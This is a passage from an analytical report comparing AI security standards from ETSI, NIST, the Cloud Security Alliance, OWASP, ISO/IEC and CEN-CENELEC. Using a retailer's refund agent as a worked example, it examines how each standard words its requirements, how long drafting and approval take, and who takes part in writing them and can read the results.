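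At the other extreme, developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. An assessor can download the component, compute its hash and compare it with the published one in a few minutes. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer published the hash, but the file may have been unsafe already. The check also doesn't help the retailer, which uses the model over the internet and never receives the file.

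The provision closest to the refund problem limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those "required for functionality". An assessor can list the agent's permissions and check what each one is for, but can't test whether they are required until someone has written down the agent's function. The result then depends on how the retailer describes that function. Unlimited refunds may qualify if the function is "to resolve complaints", but not if it is "to refund returned goods, up to £50, to the card that paid".

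ETSI leaves much of this detail to companion documents. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, a guide to the British code on which the standard builds, also contains scenarios and practical solutions for meeting the provisions. The British government commissioned it from Sotiropoulos, a security architect, who notes that the examples are not exhaustive. Another ETSI document covers how to assess whether an organisation conforms. According to Wired-Gov, a British service that republishes official news, that document was still in development in January 2026, after the standard had appeared, so assessors who started early had to devise their own tests.

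### How a NIST overlay works

NIST's overlays adapt controls from its general catalogue, SP 800-53, to AI. *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select a control, modify it, fill in values it leaves open or add guidance for a particular use. Organisations that already apply the catalogue can then cover AI without learning a new framework.

Pillitteri and Vassilev's method is to choose a use for AI, assess its risks, select and adapt controls for those risks, and compare the result with the controls that an organisation already has. As an illustration, they list 11 possible controls for model poisoning, including least privilege, software integrity checks and input screening. The comparison matters because an organisation may already have a suitable control that it hasn't yet applied to its AI system. For example, it might check its accounting software for tampering but not its model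 files.

A NIST (2026) outline applies the method to predictive AI, which estimates outcomes from past data. It covers a model that uses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail and orders maintenance, and another that screens job applicants' CVs. The outline matches attacks in NIST's taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, marks the controls that an organisation should already have, and adapts them to AI. It contains 11 worked examples and names another 48 controls as candidates.

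The example below shows a control on vulnerability scanning, numbered RA-05, before and after.

| Part of the control | In SP 800-53 | In the overlay outline |
|---|---|---|
| When to scan | A blank for the organisation to fill in | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets according to risk |
| What to scan | The system and the applications on it | The same, with advice to consider machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries, computing resources and model files |
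| Attacks addressed | None named | Two entries in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI |

The overlay makes the control only partly more specific. An assessor can check that a scan took place at deployment. But NIST does not define a "significant" change, and it leaves each organisation to set the remaining intervals.

All 11 examples add discussion, which is guidance, and none changes what a control requires. Only the example on scanning also fills in a blank. An auditor who looked only at the least privilege requirement would find nothing new, but the added discussion explains that the control applies to AI agents and other non-human users as well as to people, and suggests separate identities for the different parts of an AI system. For the retailer, that would mean giving the agent its own account in the payment system instead of an employee's.

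Some of the guidance would not carry over well to other kinds of AI. One example recommends examining input for commands in much the same way as software detects SQL injection. That may work for sensor readings, which have a fixed format. It would be poor advice for a language model that reads customers' emails, because an instruction in ordinary English has no fixed form to look for. NIST plans separate volumes for generative AI, AI developers and agents, but the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no draft overlay beyond the predictive outline in October 2026. ("Super Intelligence" has been the federal government's term for all AI since September.)

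The outline also assumes that an organisation already manages security risk systematically and has implemented NIST's standard set of controls for systems where a failure would do moderate harm. A federal agency will have done both, but a retailer with 200 staff probably has not. The retailer could borrow individual ideas from an overlay, but would have to do a lot of other work before using one as NIST intends.

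### A matrix of controls and a list of tests

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes an AI Controls Matrix that is less dependent on another catalogue. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes it as a spreadsheet of 247 control objectives in 18 domains, covering data centres and encryption as well as models. One domain, with 13 controls, is specifically about model security. For each objective, the spreadsheet lists the owner, the stage of the system's life and the threats it addresses, which are among the things the retailer had to work out for itself.

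The matrix uses five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, AI customer and cloud service provider. This avoids much of the confusion over ETSI's "developers". The company that trained the retailer's model would be the model provider. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) is for companies that build applications on top of models, so it would cover the retailer. An application provider is accountable for controls in its own infrastructure and in the products it offers, so the £50 limit would clearly be the retailer's job.

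The alliance keeps its advice on implementing and checking the controls separate from the objectives. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) contains recommendations for each role and for assessors. A company can also answer a 320-question questionnaire about itself or send it to a supplier. The questionnaire is convenient for a buyer, but a supplier's "yes" is much weaker evidence than a test in which a £50.01 refund is held.

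OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) comes closest to a list of tests. Each of its 191 requirements begins with "Verify that", and OWASP intends each to be something a person can verify. An accompanying wiki describes the threat behind each requirement, the steps and evidence for checking it, and known weaknesses in the available tools.

The standard has three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that face customers, handle personal data or make consequential decisions. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other targets that attract sophisticated attackers. The retailer's agent deals with customers and handles their addresses, so it belongs at Level 2.

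A pre-release chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, shows how the levels build on each other. At Level 1, the software that runs an agent must block financial transfers and other irreversible actions until a person approves them. Level 2 requires that the approver see the full details, including the recipient and the amount, and that the approval work only once and only for those details. Otherwise an attacker might get an employee to approve a £60 refund and then change it to £600. Level 3 adds tested ways to undo an action where feasible.

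Another Level 2 requirement in the draft is that ordinary code or a separate rule-checking program, not the model, must make every decision about access. The retailer's "enforced outside the model" is the same principle. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard's summary for the assurance company LRQA, confirms that the released version also includes human approval for high-impact actions.

This much detail creates a lot of work. The draft chapter has 45 requirements, 34 of them at Level 1 or 2, and the finished standard has 12 chapters. Some of the 34 don't apply to the retailer because they concern groups of cooperating agents, but it would still need to read them to find that out. A company with one agent may reasonably start with approvals, permissions and spending limits.

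Even when a requirement begins with "Verify that", a company can easily meet it without becoming much safer. One in version 1.0 reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule". Rotating a credential, such as a password or digital key, means replacing it with a new one so that a stolen copy stops working. An assessor can easily check this requirement, but a company whose schedule was to replace its credentials once a decade would pass.

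### General or specific wording

General wording lasts longer. NIST wrote its control on least privilege before companies used AI agents, and the overlay applies it to agents by adding a paragraph of discussion. General wording also fits more systems. A bank, a hospital and a retailer can all limit an agent's permissions to what it needs, whereas a £50 cap would be useless to the hospital and far too low for most of the bank's payments.

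Each organisation has to decide what a general requirement means for its own system, and two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same agent. If a supplier and a customer disagree about whether a system can "withstand" attacks, they can't settle the dispute by referring to the wording.

OWASP's older standard for web applications, on which it modelled AISVS, shows how precise a requirement can be. HCL Software's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard Report* lists requirements that passwords have at least 12 characters and that an account allow no more than 100 failed login attempts an hour. A tester can check both without using judgement. But the figures rest on assumptions about how fast attackers can guess passwords, so someone has to revise the figures when those assumptions change.

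Requirements for AI may go out of date sooner. AISVS devotes a whole chapter to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, and developers would have little use for that chapter if they moved to another protocol. A test that uses a fixed set of 3,000 sample injections would become easier to pass once developers had trained their models on those samples. The retailer's figure could also become outdated. If the retailer began selling furniture at £400 an item, employees would have to approve nearly every refund and would probably stop reading the requests carefully.

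Specific wording can also rule out better methods. The retailer's rule requires a named employee to approve refunds, so it would not allow a separate fraud-detection program to do it, even if the program made fewer mistakes than a tired employee. A published threshold also helps attackers. If a popular standard set the limit at £50 for everyone, criminals would know to ask for £49. The retailer can keep its own figure private.

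Writers can get some of the benefits of both specific and general wording by separating the stable part of a requirement from the details that vary. NIST leaves blanks for values that differ between organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP put advice on implementation and testing in separate documents, which they can revise without changing the requirement. For encrypted connections, the AISVS draft simply requires current recommended protocols and gives "TLS 1.3 or later" as an example, so the wording won't need to change when a new version of TLS is released.

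For refunds, a shared standard might read: "The operator shall set the largest refund that an agent can issue without a person's approval, and shall enforce that limit outside the model." The retailer would fill in £50, and an assessor would use the tests above to check that figure against the payment system. But a company could fill in £1 million and still comply. The standard could make that harder by also requiring the operator to record how much it would lose if an attacker obtained the maximum refund every time, and who in the company had accepted that loss.

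## Review and approval, and how long they take

The retailer can adopt its own refund rule as soon as its managers agree to it. A rule that thousands of other organisations will rely on needs to be checked by more people first, and publishers of AI security guidance do this in very different ways. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes the voluntary guidelines that US agencies write from formal standards. An agency can publish a guideline once its own staff are satisfied, but a standard needs agreement among people from many companies and countries. Reaching that agreement took four years for one recent AI security standard and, by one count, eight months for another.

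### Who comments and who votes

NIST staff publish a concept paper or a draft, invite comments from anyone, revise the text and publish the final version. Commenters can say that a control is impractical or that NIST has overlooked an attack, but they have no vote, so NIST can publish over their objections. OWASP's volunteers also approve their own documents, and they released both of OWASP's lists without needing an outside body to agree.

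Consensus in standards bodies doesn't require unanimity. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, voting guidance from one of Europe's official standards bodies, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". One supplier therefore can't veto a requirement it dislikes, but if small businesses in general kept objecting, the committee would have to keep looking for wording they could accept.

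ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish joint standards on information technology, test for consensus several times. A working group of experts writes a committee draft, and the countries on the committee comment on it while large changes, such as adding a missing topic or correcting the scope, are still fairly easy. The committee then sends a draft international standard to all member countries, whose standards bodies consult companies, agencies and researchers at home. Many of these people had no part in writing the text, so they may notice wording that makes sense only to its authors.

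According to ISO, the draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 40 participating countries vote, 29 for and 11 against, the draft has 72.5% support but still fails because 27.5% of the votes are negative. The committee must then revise it. A draft that passes usually goes to a final two-month yes-or-no vote, during which countries can check how the committee handled their comments.

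ETSI's approval route is shorter for a technical specification than for a European Standard. ETSI's *Standards making process* requires only the committee that wrote a technical specification to approve it, after which ETSI's staff tidy the text and publish it. Committee members can catch technical mistakes, but nobody outside has to read it. A European Standard also needs the approval of national standards organisations, which consult people in their own countries and vote. It passes with 71% of the votes cast, weighted by country.

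ETSI saves time by combining the consultation and the vote in one 90-day period (ETSI, *NSOs Guide*, 2023). If the vote succeeds and nobody has sent a technical comment, ETSI publishes the standard. If comments lead to minor changes, the countries vote again over 60 days.

CEN and CENELEC, which are jointly writing the standards for the EU's AI Act, separate review from approval. A working group first agrees on a draft. For the AI Act, the European Commission also assesses whether each draft fits the law. National standards bodies then collect comments and vote in a public enquiry. After the committee has dealt with the comments, the revised draft goes to a formal vote. Under CEN's guidance, a country that approved the draft at the enquiry may reject it at the formal vote only if the text has changed substantially since then or the assessment was negative. The formal vote is therefore mostly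 a check for mistakes the committee introduced while revising the draft.

### How long each route took

ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), is the international standard on attacks against AI. Work on it began on 15 September 2022, according to Germany's standards institute, under the earlier title *Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems* (2025). The closest counterpart for the AI Act is CEN-CENELEC's draft European Standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. It is meant for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring, but other organisations may apply it too.

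The table gives the months since the first date listed for each document, rounded to the nearest whole month.

| Document | Stage | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Work begins | 15 September 2022 | 0 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Committee draft ballot closes | 21 March 2024 | 18 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draft standard issued | April 2025 | 31 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Enquiry on the draft closes | 10 July 2025 | 34 |
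| ISO/IEC 27090 | Final draft registered | 12 March 2026 | 42 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Final draft issued | June 2026 | 45 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published | 14 October 2026 | 49 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Technical specification with the baseline requirements | April 2025 | 0 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Draft European Standard issued | September 2025 | 5 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted | 8 December 2025 | 8 |
| prEN 18282 | Commission requests AI Act standards | May 2023 | 0 |
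| prEN 18282 | Planned date for the enquiry | 27 August 2025 | 27 |
| prEN 18282 | Enquiry begins | 7 May 2026 | 36 |
| prEN 18282 | Forecast publication | 12 January 2027 | 44 |
| NIST overlays | Concept paper | 14 August 2025 | 0 |
| NIST overlays | Outline of the first overlay | 8 January 2026 | 5 |
| NIST overlays | Project renamed, with no full draft listed | 20 October 2026 | 14 |
| OWASP list for agents | Released after more than a year's work | December 2025 | over 12 |

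The totals are not directly comparable because they start at different stages of the work. ISO/IEC's starts in September 2022, when its committee had only a topic, while ETSI's starts in April 2025, when it had a finished specification.

Voting took up little of the four years ISO/IEC spent on the standard. The enquiry lasted about 12 weeks, from 16 April, when BSI released the draft in Britain as *Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems* (2025), to 10 July. Together, the enquiry and the two-month final vote took roughly five months out of 49. Most of the rest fell into three long gaps: 18 months up to the close of the first ballot, 13 more before the draft standard, and eight between the enquiry and the final draft. In those gaps, committees write the text and work through comments, which can be slow, and shortening the votes would do little about that.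 On the AI Act's risk management standard, for example, the working group had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

The standard's scope narrowed over four years of review. At the committee stage, ISO/IEC described the subject as "security threats and failures", but by publication this had become threats and compromises specific to AI systems. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page by a specialist consultancy, criticizes the standard for largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders, though a committee that wanted a clear boundary between security and quality might consider that a strength. The committee was also able to add new threats as it worked. The standard covers prompt injection, which few people had heard of when the work began, 11 weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

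The AI Act draft has missed several dates. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, gives April 2025 as the original deadline for adopting the standards and August 2026 as the new one, though Euronews (2025) gives the original date as August 2025. The presentation attributes the delay to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard.

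At least part of the delay to the cybersecurity draft had a good reason. By November 2025 the working group had finished its discussions with other groups and sent the text to the Commission for a preview. The Commission found that the draft did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, and ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reported in a December newsletter that the drafters had begun a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". The enquiry opened more than eight months after the planned date. If the Commission had found the same faults after publication, companies might have bought and applied a standard that gave them no presumption of compliance with the Act.

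NIST's overlays have been slow even though they need no vote. In 2025 NIST aimed to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. By the end of that fiscal year it had published only the outline, and it still listed no full draft in October 2026. NIST needs no other body's consent, so the delay must come from drafting, handling comments or the agency's own priorities. OWASP can also publish when it likes, yet it spent longer on its agent list than the eight months ETSI took to turn a specification into a European Standard.

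### Why ETSI was quick, and what speed cost

According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI based its standard on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies and on the British code of practice, which had already gone through a global consultation in 2024. Counted from that consultation, the process took between 11 and 23 months, depending on when in 2024 the count starts. That is more than eight months but less than half of ISO/IEC's 49.

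The document was also easier to agree on. It runs to 16 pages and leaves most of the detail to companion documents. ETSI approved it under its procedure for standards that its own members propose, so it didn't have to be checked against legal requirements, the step that held up the AI Act draft.

The national consultation seems to have changed very little. The draft appeared in September 2025 and ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December, too soon for a 90-day consultation followed by a 60-day second vote. Under ETSI's rules, that means the countries approved the text in the first vote, without technical comments that led to changes. The draft and the final version have the same table of contents, down to the page numbers, and the same 25 references.

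A closer reading would have caught some mistakes. The references include the outdated taxonomy and a 2022 draft of NIST's risk management framework alongside the finished 2023 version, and the definition of "affected entities" is puzzling. These mistakes are small, and none would lead the retailer to set up its refund agent badly. The unfinished companion document on assessment was a bigger loss.

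It is hard to tell how much of this came from haste. A country that approves a text without comment may have found it sound or may not have read it closely, and the public record looks the same either way. Even a longer procedure might miss a wrong date in a list of references. ETSI's experience does support the idea that prior consultation can replace much of the drafting stage. It is weaker evidence about the final review, because that review seems to have involved so little work.

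Borrowed text works less well if it was written for a different purpose. CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, out to enquiry for direct adoption. But it doesn't cover all of the AI Act's requirements for quality management, so JTC 21, their joint AI committee, also had to write a new standard to cover those requirements.

### The dispute over the AI Act standards

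By autumn 2025 the delays threatened the law's timetable. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and CEN and CENELEC expected the first standards around then or later. On 30 September their technical boards, which oversee all their committees, stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Act until the enquiries on the requested standards were complete.

Two weeks later the boards adopted stronger measures, which ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes. If a draft passed the enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. The boards also asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally settle the content themselves, would then receive these drafts for information and final comments.

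Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, called the decision unprecedented and reported strong opposition among the specialists involved. The next day, leaders of several of the standards projects sent a letter asking for the usual procedure to be restored. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they objected that having handpicked experts finish the drafts would break the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, reports that some drafters also thought the measures would seriously harm standardisation.

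CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends the measures as exceptional and temporary, and notes that each draft would still go to its working group and then to an enquiry open to everyone. If a draft skipped the formal vote, the committee would deal with any outstanding comments in the next version, which it would start straight after publication. The Commission supported the boards and attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. JTC 21's chair took the experts' concerns into account when drawing up a plan to carry out the measures.

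The objection to skipping the formal vote is the weaker of the two. If the text doesn't change after the enquiry, countries have little left to check in a second vote. CEN's 2017 guidance already allows the formal vote to be skipped under certain conditions, and warns countries to approve a draft at the enquiry only if they could accept it without the changes they asked for in their comments.

But leaving the text unchanged means that mistakes found during the vote can't be corrected before publication. Suppose a country likes a 50-page draft but notices that one definition leaves out agents by mistake. Normally it could vote yes and expect the committee to correct the definition before publication. Under the exceptional measure, it must either vote against the whole draft or let the mistake be published. ETSI's ordinary procedure is nearly as fast and avoids this problem, because its committee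 considers technical comments before publication and calls a second vote if it makes minor changes.

The drafting groups are harder to defend. CEN's own guidance treats agreement within the working group as the first measure of consensus, and people who see a nearly finished draft have less influence on it than those who write it. But a large group can argue over hundreds of comments without ever finishing, and the experts chosen were already taking part. The project leaders also had a personal stake, because the measure could take control of a draft away from them. If the Commission is right that few participants have the necessary expertise, using a small group might sacrifice little technical quality, but the people left out might not agree with the draft and could object at the enquiry.

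There is some evidence that the ordinary procedure could deliver the standards. The first AI Act draft to reach the enquiry was on quality management. Its working group had unanimously agreed to it on 14 October, the day the boards' meeting began, so the drafting groups played no part in it. The cybersecurity draft is little evidence for or against the drafting groups, because it probably wasn't among the six. CMS lists the fast-tracked subjects as trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The cybersecurity draft's forecast publication date, in January 2027, misses the boards' target of the last quarter of 2026.

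In November 2025 the Commission also proposed that the high-risk rules should apply only once standards and other support were available. This would remove the main reason for haste, since companies would no longer have to comply without a standard. But any further delay to the standards would also make the public wait longer for the law's protection.

### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began an experiment with "zero drafts", detailed proposals that it writes with public input before any standards body takes up the subject. NIST first chooses a topic and publishes an outline or concept paper. It then writes a full draft, revises it after comments, and submits it to a standards body, whose members may change it as they like. People can comment by email or at listening sessions without joining a committee. NIST hopes this will speed up the development of standards and bring in wider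 input, two aims that usually conflict.

NIST offered four topics and took up two: public documentation of datasets and models, and the testing of AI systems. Both matter to security, though neither is specifically about it. For instance, a buyer can use good documentation to learn where a model's training data came from.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), appeared in July 2026 as the first full draft, 16 months after the project began. NIST took comments until 16 September and described the next version as "possibly final". For testing, NIST consulted on an outline from 15 July to 12 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on outline*, and still had only an outline at the end of July 2026. Neither document had reached a standards body by then.

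Nobody can yet tell whether the method saves time, and Jesse Dunietz, who leads the project, presents this as an open question in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. The early dates aren't encouraging. ISO/IEC took 18 months to get from nothing to the close of its first ballot on 27090. If NIST spends about 18 months on a draft that saves a committee the same amount of time, the standard comes out no sooner. The total time falls only if the committee also gets through the later stages faster, perhaps because people have already raised the main objections. But those who lost an argument at NIST may raise it again, since they haven't voted on anything.

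ETSI's experience is more promising, but the British government had its own reasons to write and publish a code, and the text was useful before ETSI saw it. Zero drafts could also be useful on their own. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), an announcement from the body that coordinates American standards work, reports NIST's view that the templates could help organisations without the resources to write their own. If so, the project may be worthwhile even if it never speeds up a standard.

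### When slow approval is worth the wait

The best argument for slow consensus is that countries and companies give something up when they accept a formal standard. ETSI's rules require national bodies to adopt a new European Standard as their own and withdraw any that conflict with it. For the AI baseline, the deadline was 30 September 2026. A supplier can then work to one text across Europe instead of a different one in each country. Governments would be unlikely to accept these obligations for a document they had no chance to reject. A company required by contract to follow a standard is also more likely to accept it if its own industry could comment on it than if a rival's employees wrote it alone.

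Slow review can also prevent errors, as the Commission's review of prEN 18282 did, though there is less general evidence for this. ISO27001security's blog post *AI security standard 27090* mocks ISO's "sausage machine" but grants that ISO improves its standards from one edition to the next and that the best become a stable base for a market. That supports patience with first editions, but it also implies that ISO, like OWASP, corrects some faults only after publication.

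One reason to release guidance quickly is that organisations are already running AI systems. According to the same blog post, risks and controls change daily, while an ISO standard takes three years or more. A long procedure doesn't guarantee good coverage of new attacks, either. In the contents list of prEN 18282, most of the attacks that the AI Act names, such as data poisoning, get around two pages each, while all threats specific to generative AI together get about one page. Readers who try early guidance on real systems can also find faults that a committee would miss in a meeting.

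While ETSI is preparing a European Standard, national standards bodies accept a "standstill", which bars them from doing work of their own that could prejudice it. This prevents conflicting standards, but it also means that a country can't easily fill the gap with a national standard if the European one is late. The standstill doesn't apply to government agencies or open communities, so companies often have to use their guidance in the meantime.

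As a rough calculation, delaying guidance for a further *t* months of review is worthwhile if *pc* is greater than *dt*. Here *d* is the monthly cost to each organisation of having no guidance, *p* is the probability that the early text contains a serious mistake that the review would remove, and *c* is the cost to each organisation of correcting that mistake later.

Suppose ten more months of review would cost the retailer £1,000, at £100 a month, and the chance of a serious mistake is 20% (all figures here are invented). If correcting the mistake means changing a setting and repeating a few tests, at a cost of £500, the review saves an expected £100 and isn't worth the wait. If the wording is in supplier contracts and an assessor has issued a certificate based on it, correction might cost £20,000. The review would then save an expected £4,000, so the retailer should wait. The review breaks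 even if correction costs £5,000.

This leaves out any losses to attackers before someone notices the mistake, which should be counted in *c*. It also assumes that the correction reaches everyone who adopted the early text. Both are reasons for more review of measures that could do serious damage if wrong, even in an informal guide.

Fast publication therefore suits lists of attacks, sample tests and advice on configuring particular tools, because these go out of date quickly and a company can replace them without anyone else's agreement. Slow consensus suits definitions, the division of duties between supplier and customer, and requirements that laws, contracts or certificates will refer to. Most of these change less often, and when they do, many parties have to adjust at the same time.

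A publisher can also release the same text twice. ETSI's technical specification had only its committee's approval in April 2025, but companies could start using it then, eight months before the countries approved the European Standard. Buyers could see from its lower status that the wording might still change. Under the exceptional measures for the AI Act standards, by contrast, a draft that skips the formal vote gets its full status at once and is corrected later. ETSI's order is probably safer for a text that companies will use to show that they obey the law.

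## Who may take part, who pays and who can read the result

The retailer can download ETSI's baseline standard for free, according to Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025). ISO/IEC 27090 covers many of the same attacks, but the retailer would have to buy it. DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) lists the final draft from June at €233.60 or more. ETSI is more open to readers, but companies pay to join the committees that write its standards.

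"Openness" can mean that outsiders may help write a text (open participation), that they can read it and object before it is final (open drafts), or that anyone can read the finished version without paying (open access). Few publishers offer all three.

| Publisher | Who may take part | Who can read drafts | Who can read the final text | Licence and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Experts whom national bodies appoint, and partner organisations | Buyers, once the enquiry opens | Buyers | Copyright; ISO/IEC 27090 from €233.60 as a final draft |
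| CEN-CENELEC | Experts whom national bodies appoint, and partner organisations | Anyone in a member country, once the enquiry opens | Buyers, except where EU law relies on the standard | Copyright; national bodies set the price |
| ETSI | Members, who pay a fee | Everyone, once the national vote opens | Everyone | Copyright; free |
| NIST | Anyone may comment, but staff decide | Everyone | Everyone | No copyright in the US; free |
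| OWASP | Anyone may contribute, but project leaders decide | Everyone, in the case of the AI Exchange | Everyone | Free; the AI Exchange has waived its copyright |

A price of €233.60 wouldn't stop the retailer from reading a standard it had already decided to follow, but it is more of an obstacle to someone who wants to compare several before choosing one. The costs also add up, since standards often refer to other standards. ISO's *AI and information security management package* contains the two main management standards for AI and information security and costs 342 Swiss francs, compared with 380 for the two bought separately. ISO (2026) charges 135 francs for a guide to using its cybersecurity standards. Critics may also have to pay to read a draft. The April 2025 draft of 27090, on which ISO/IEC wanted comments, cost €76.70 for 46 pages in the German institute's shop, according to DIN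 Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025-04* (2025).

Every publisher needs money for editors, meetings and websites, and each way of raising it has a drawback. Selling standards keeps out some readers. Charging participants, as ETSI does, favours companies with money to spend. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, mentions accounts that the EU left ETSI out of its request for AI Act standards because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. Taxpayers fund NIST, so its work depends on the government's priorities. OWASP depends on volunteers and sponsors, and some of the sponsors sell AI security products.

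### Who can afford to take part

Fees are often the smallest burden of helping to write a standard, and staff time is a far larger one. OWASP pays about $700 a year for each CEN-CENELEC working group it joins (van der Veer, 2024, *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, a message to OWASP's board). Natalia Giorgi, who represents the trade union confederation ETUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the meetings and consolidating feedback was a full-time job. One full-time employee is 0.5% of the staff of a retailer with 200 people, but only 0.0005% of the staff of a company with 200,000. Experts also typically pay for their own travel. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents.

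A large company with offices in five EU countries can also join five national standards bodies and help form each one's position. One expert described watching people from seven countries raise their hands to voice similar opinions, then realising that they all had the same line manager.

Few participants do much of the writing. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. This favours companies that can pay someone to write, but a persistent volunteer can also have a lot of influence.

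The EU tries to make participation more equal by funding four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for work on all kinds of standards, based on averages the European Commission gave the European Ombudsman. The Commission says EU funding covers most of their costs, but Corporate Europe Observatory considers it often insufficient. The four organisations can't vote on standards, but they can lead the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, heads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment for the AI Act.

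A small firm that wants to take part directly has to start with its national body, and may get little help. In HLF Workstream 3's *Annexes survey results* (2024), a survey for an EU forum on standardisation, eight of the 14 member states that answered had no contact person for small firms, civil society or academics.

### Who writes the AI Act standards

It is hard to find out who sits on JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act standards. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's names and employers. Even the Commission's officials can see only which national body appointed each expert.

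Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

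The Commission, however, cites a 2025 survey of JTC 21's working groups in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or how they described themselves. The survey and Corporate Europe Observatory's count could both be roughly right if many consultants called themselves independent. Moving the 24 consultants out of the industry group in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would cut industry's share to 54 of 143, or 38%. But a consultant may be working for a technology company and doesn't have to say so publicly.

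The sample also leaves out many members. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts. If it had exactly 300, including all 143 people in the sample, companies and consultancies could account for anywhere from 26% of members (if none of the other 157 worked for one) to 78% (if all of them did). Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants may well have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership.

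The figures for national committees are more reliable because they come from published lists. Industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society made up only two of the British committee's 89 members and about 4% of the French committee. The makeup of these committees matters more than the head count in JTC 21, because they decide how their countries vote.

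A majority from industry doesn't prove that companies have distorted the standards. The Commission argues that the work needs their technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users. It also rejected a proposal to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to this work, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

The best evidence that companies have influenced the content of standards concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed to use it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001. It treats risk as risk to an organisation, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert said the international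 definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

That account comes from an anonymous participant in the dispute, but the Commission confirmed the mismatch and ruled the standard unsuitable. The review stopped the companies from getting their way, but the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

### The same companies in several bodies

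Some companies also take part in many AI security initiatives. Zenity's *Coalition Chaos* maps 18 of them, including government programmes, industry alliances and open communities. Google and Microsoft are each in ten, and Anthropic is in eight. Some of the newest initiatives have not published a list of participants, so the true numbers may be higher.

This is partly unavoidable, since these companies run many of the models that the guidance is meant to protect. Zenity points out that many other companies also take part. The Open Secure AI Alliance, for example, has more than 100 companies and excludes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting memberships also doesn't show who wrote what. But agreement between two documents is weaker evidence that both are right if the same companies helped to write them.

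Shared membership hasn't produced much coordination either. Seven of the initiatives work on the security of agents. Six of them, including those of OWASP, NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, have no joint working group, although several share corporate backers. Zenity warns that they could settle on incompatible rules, and suggests an industry body to track who is doing what. Zenity has an interest because it sells security for agents. It also sponsors one of the six, the Coalition for Secure AI, and has a seat on its governing board.

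### OWASP's sponsors

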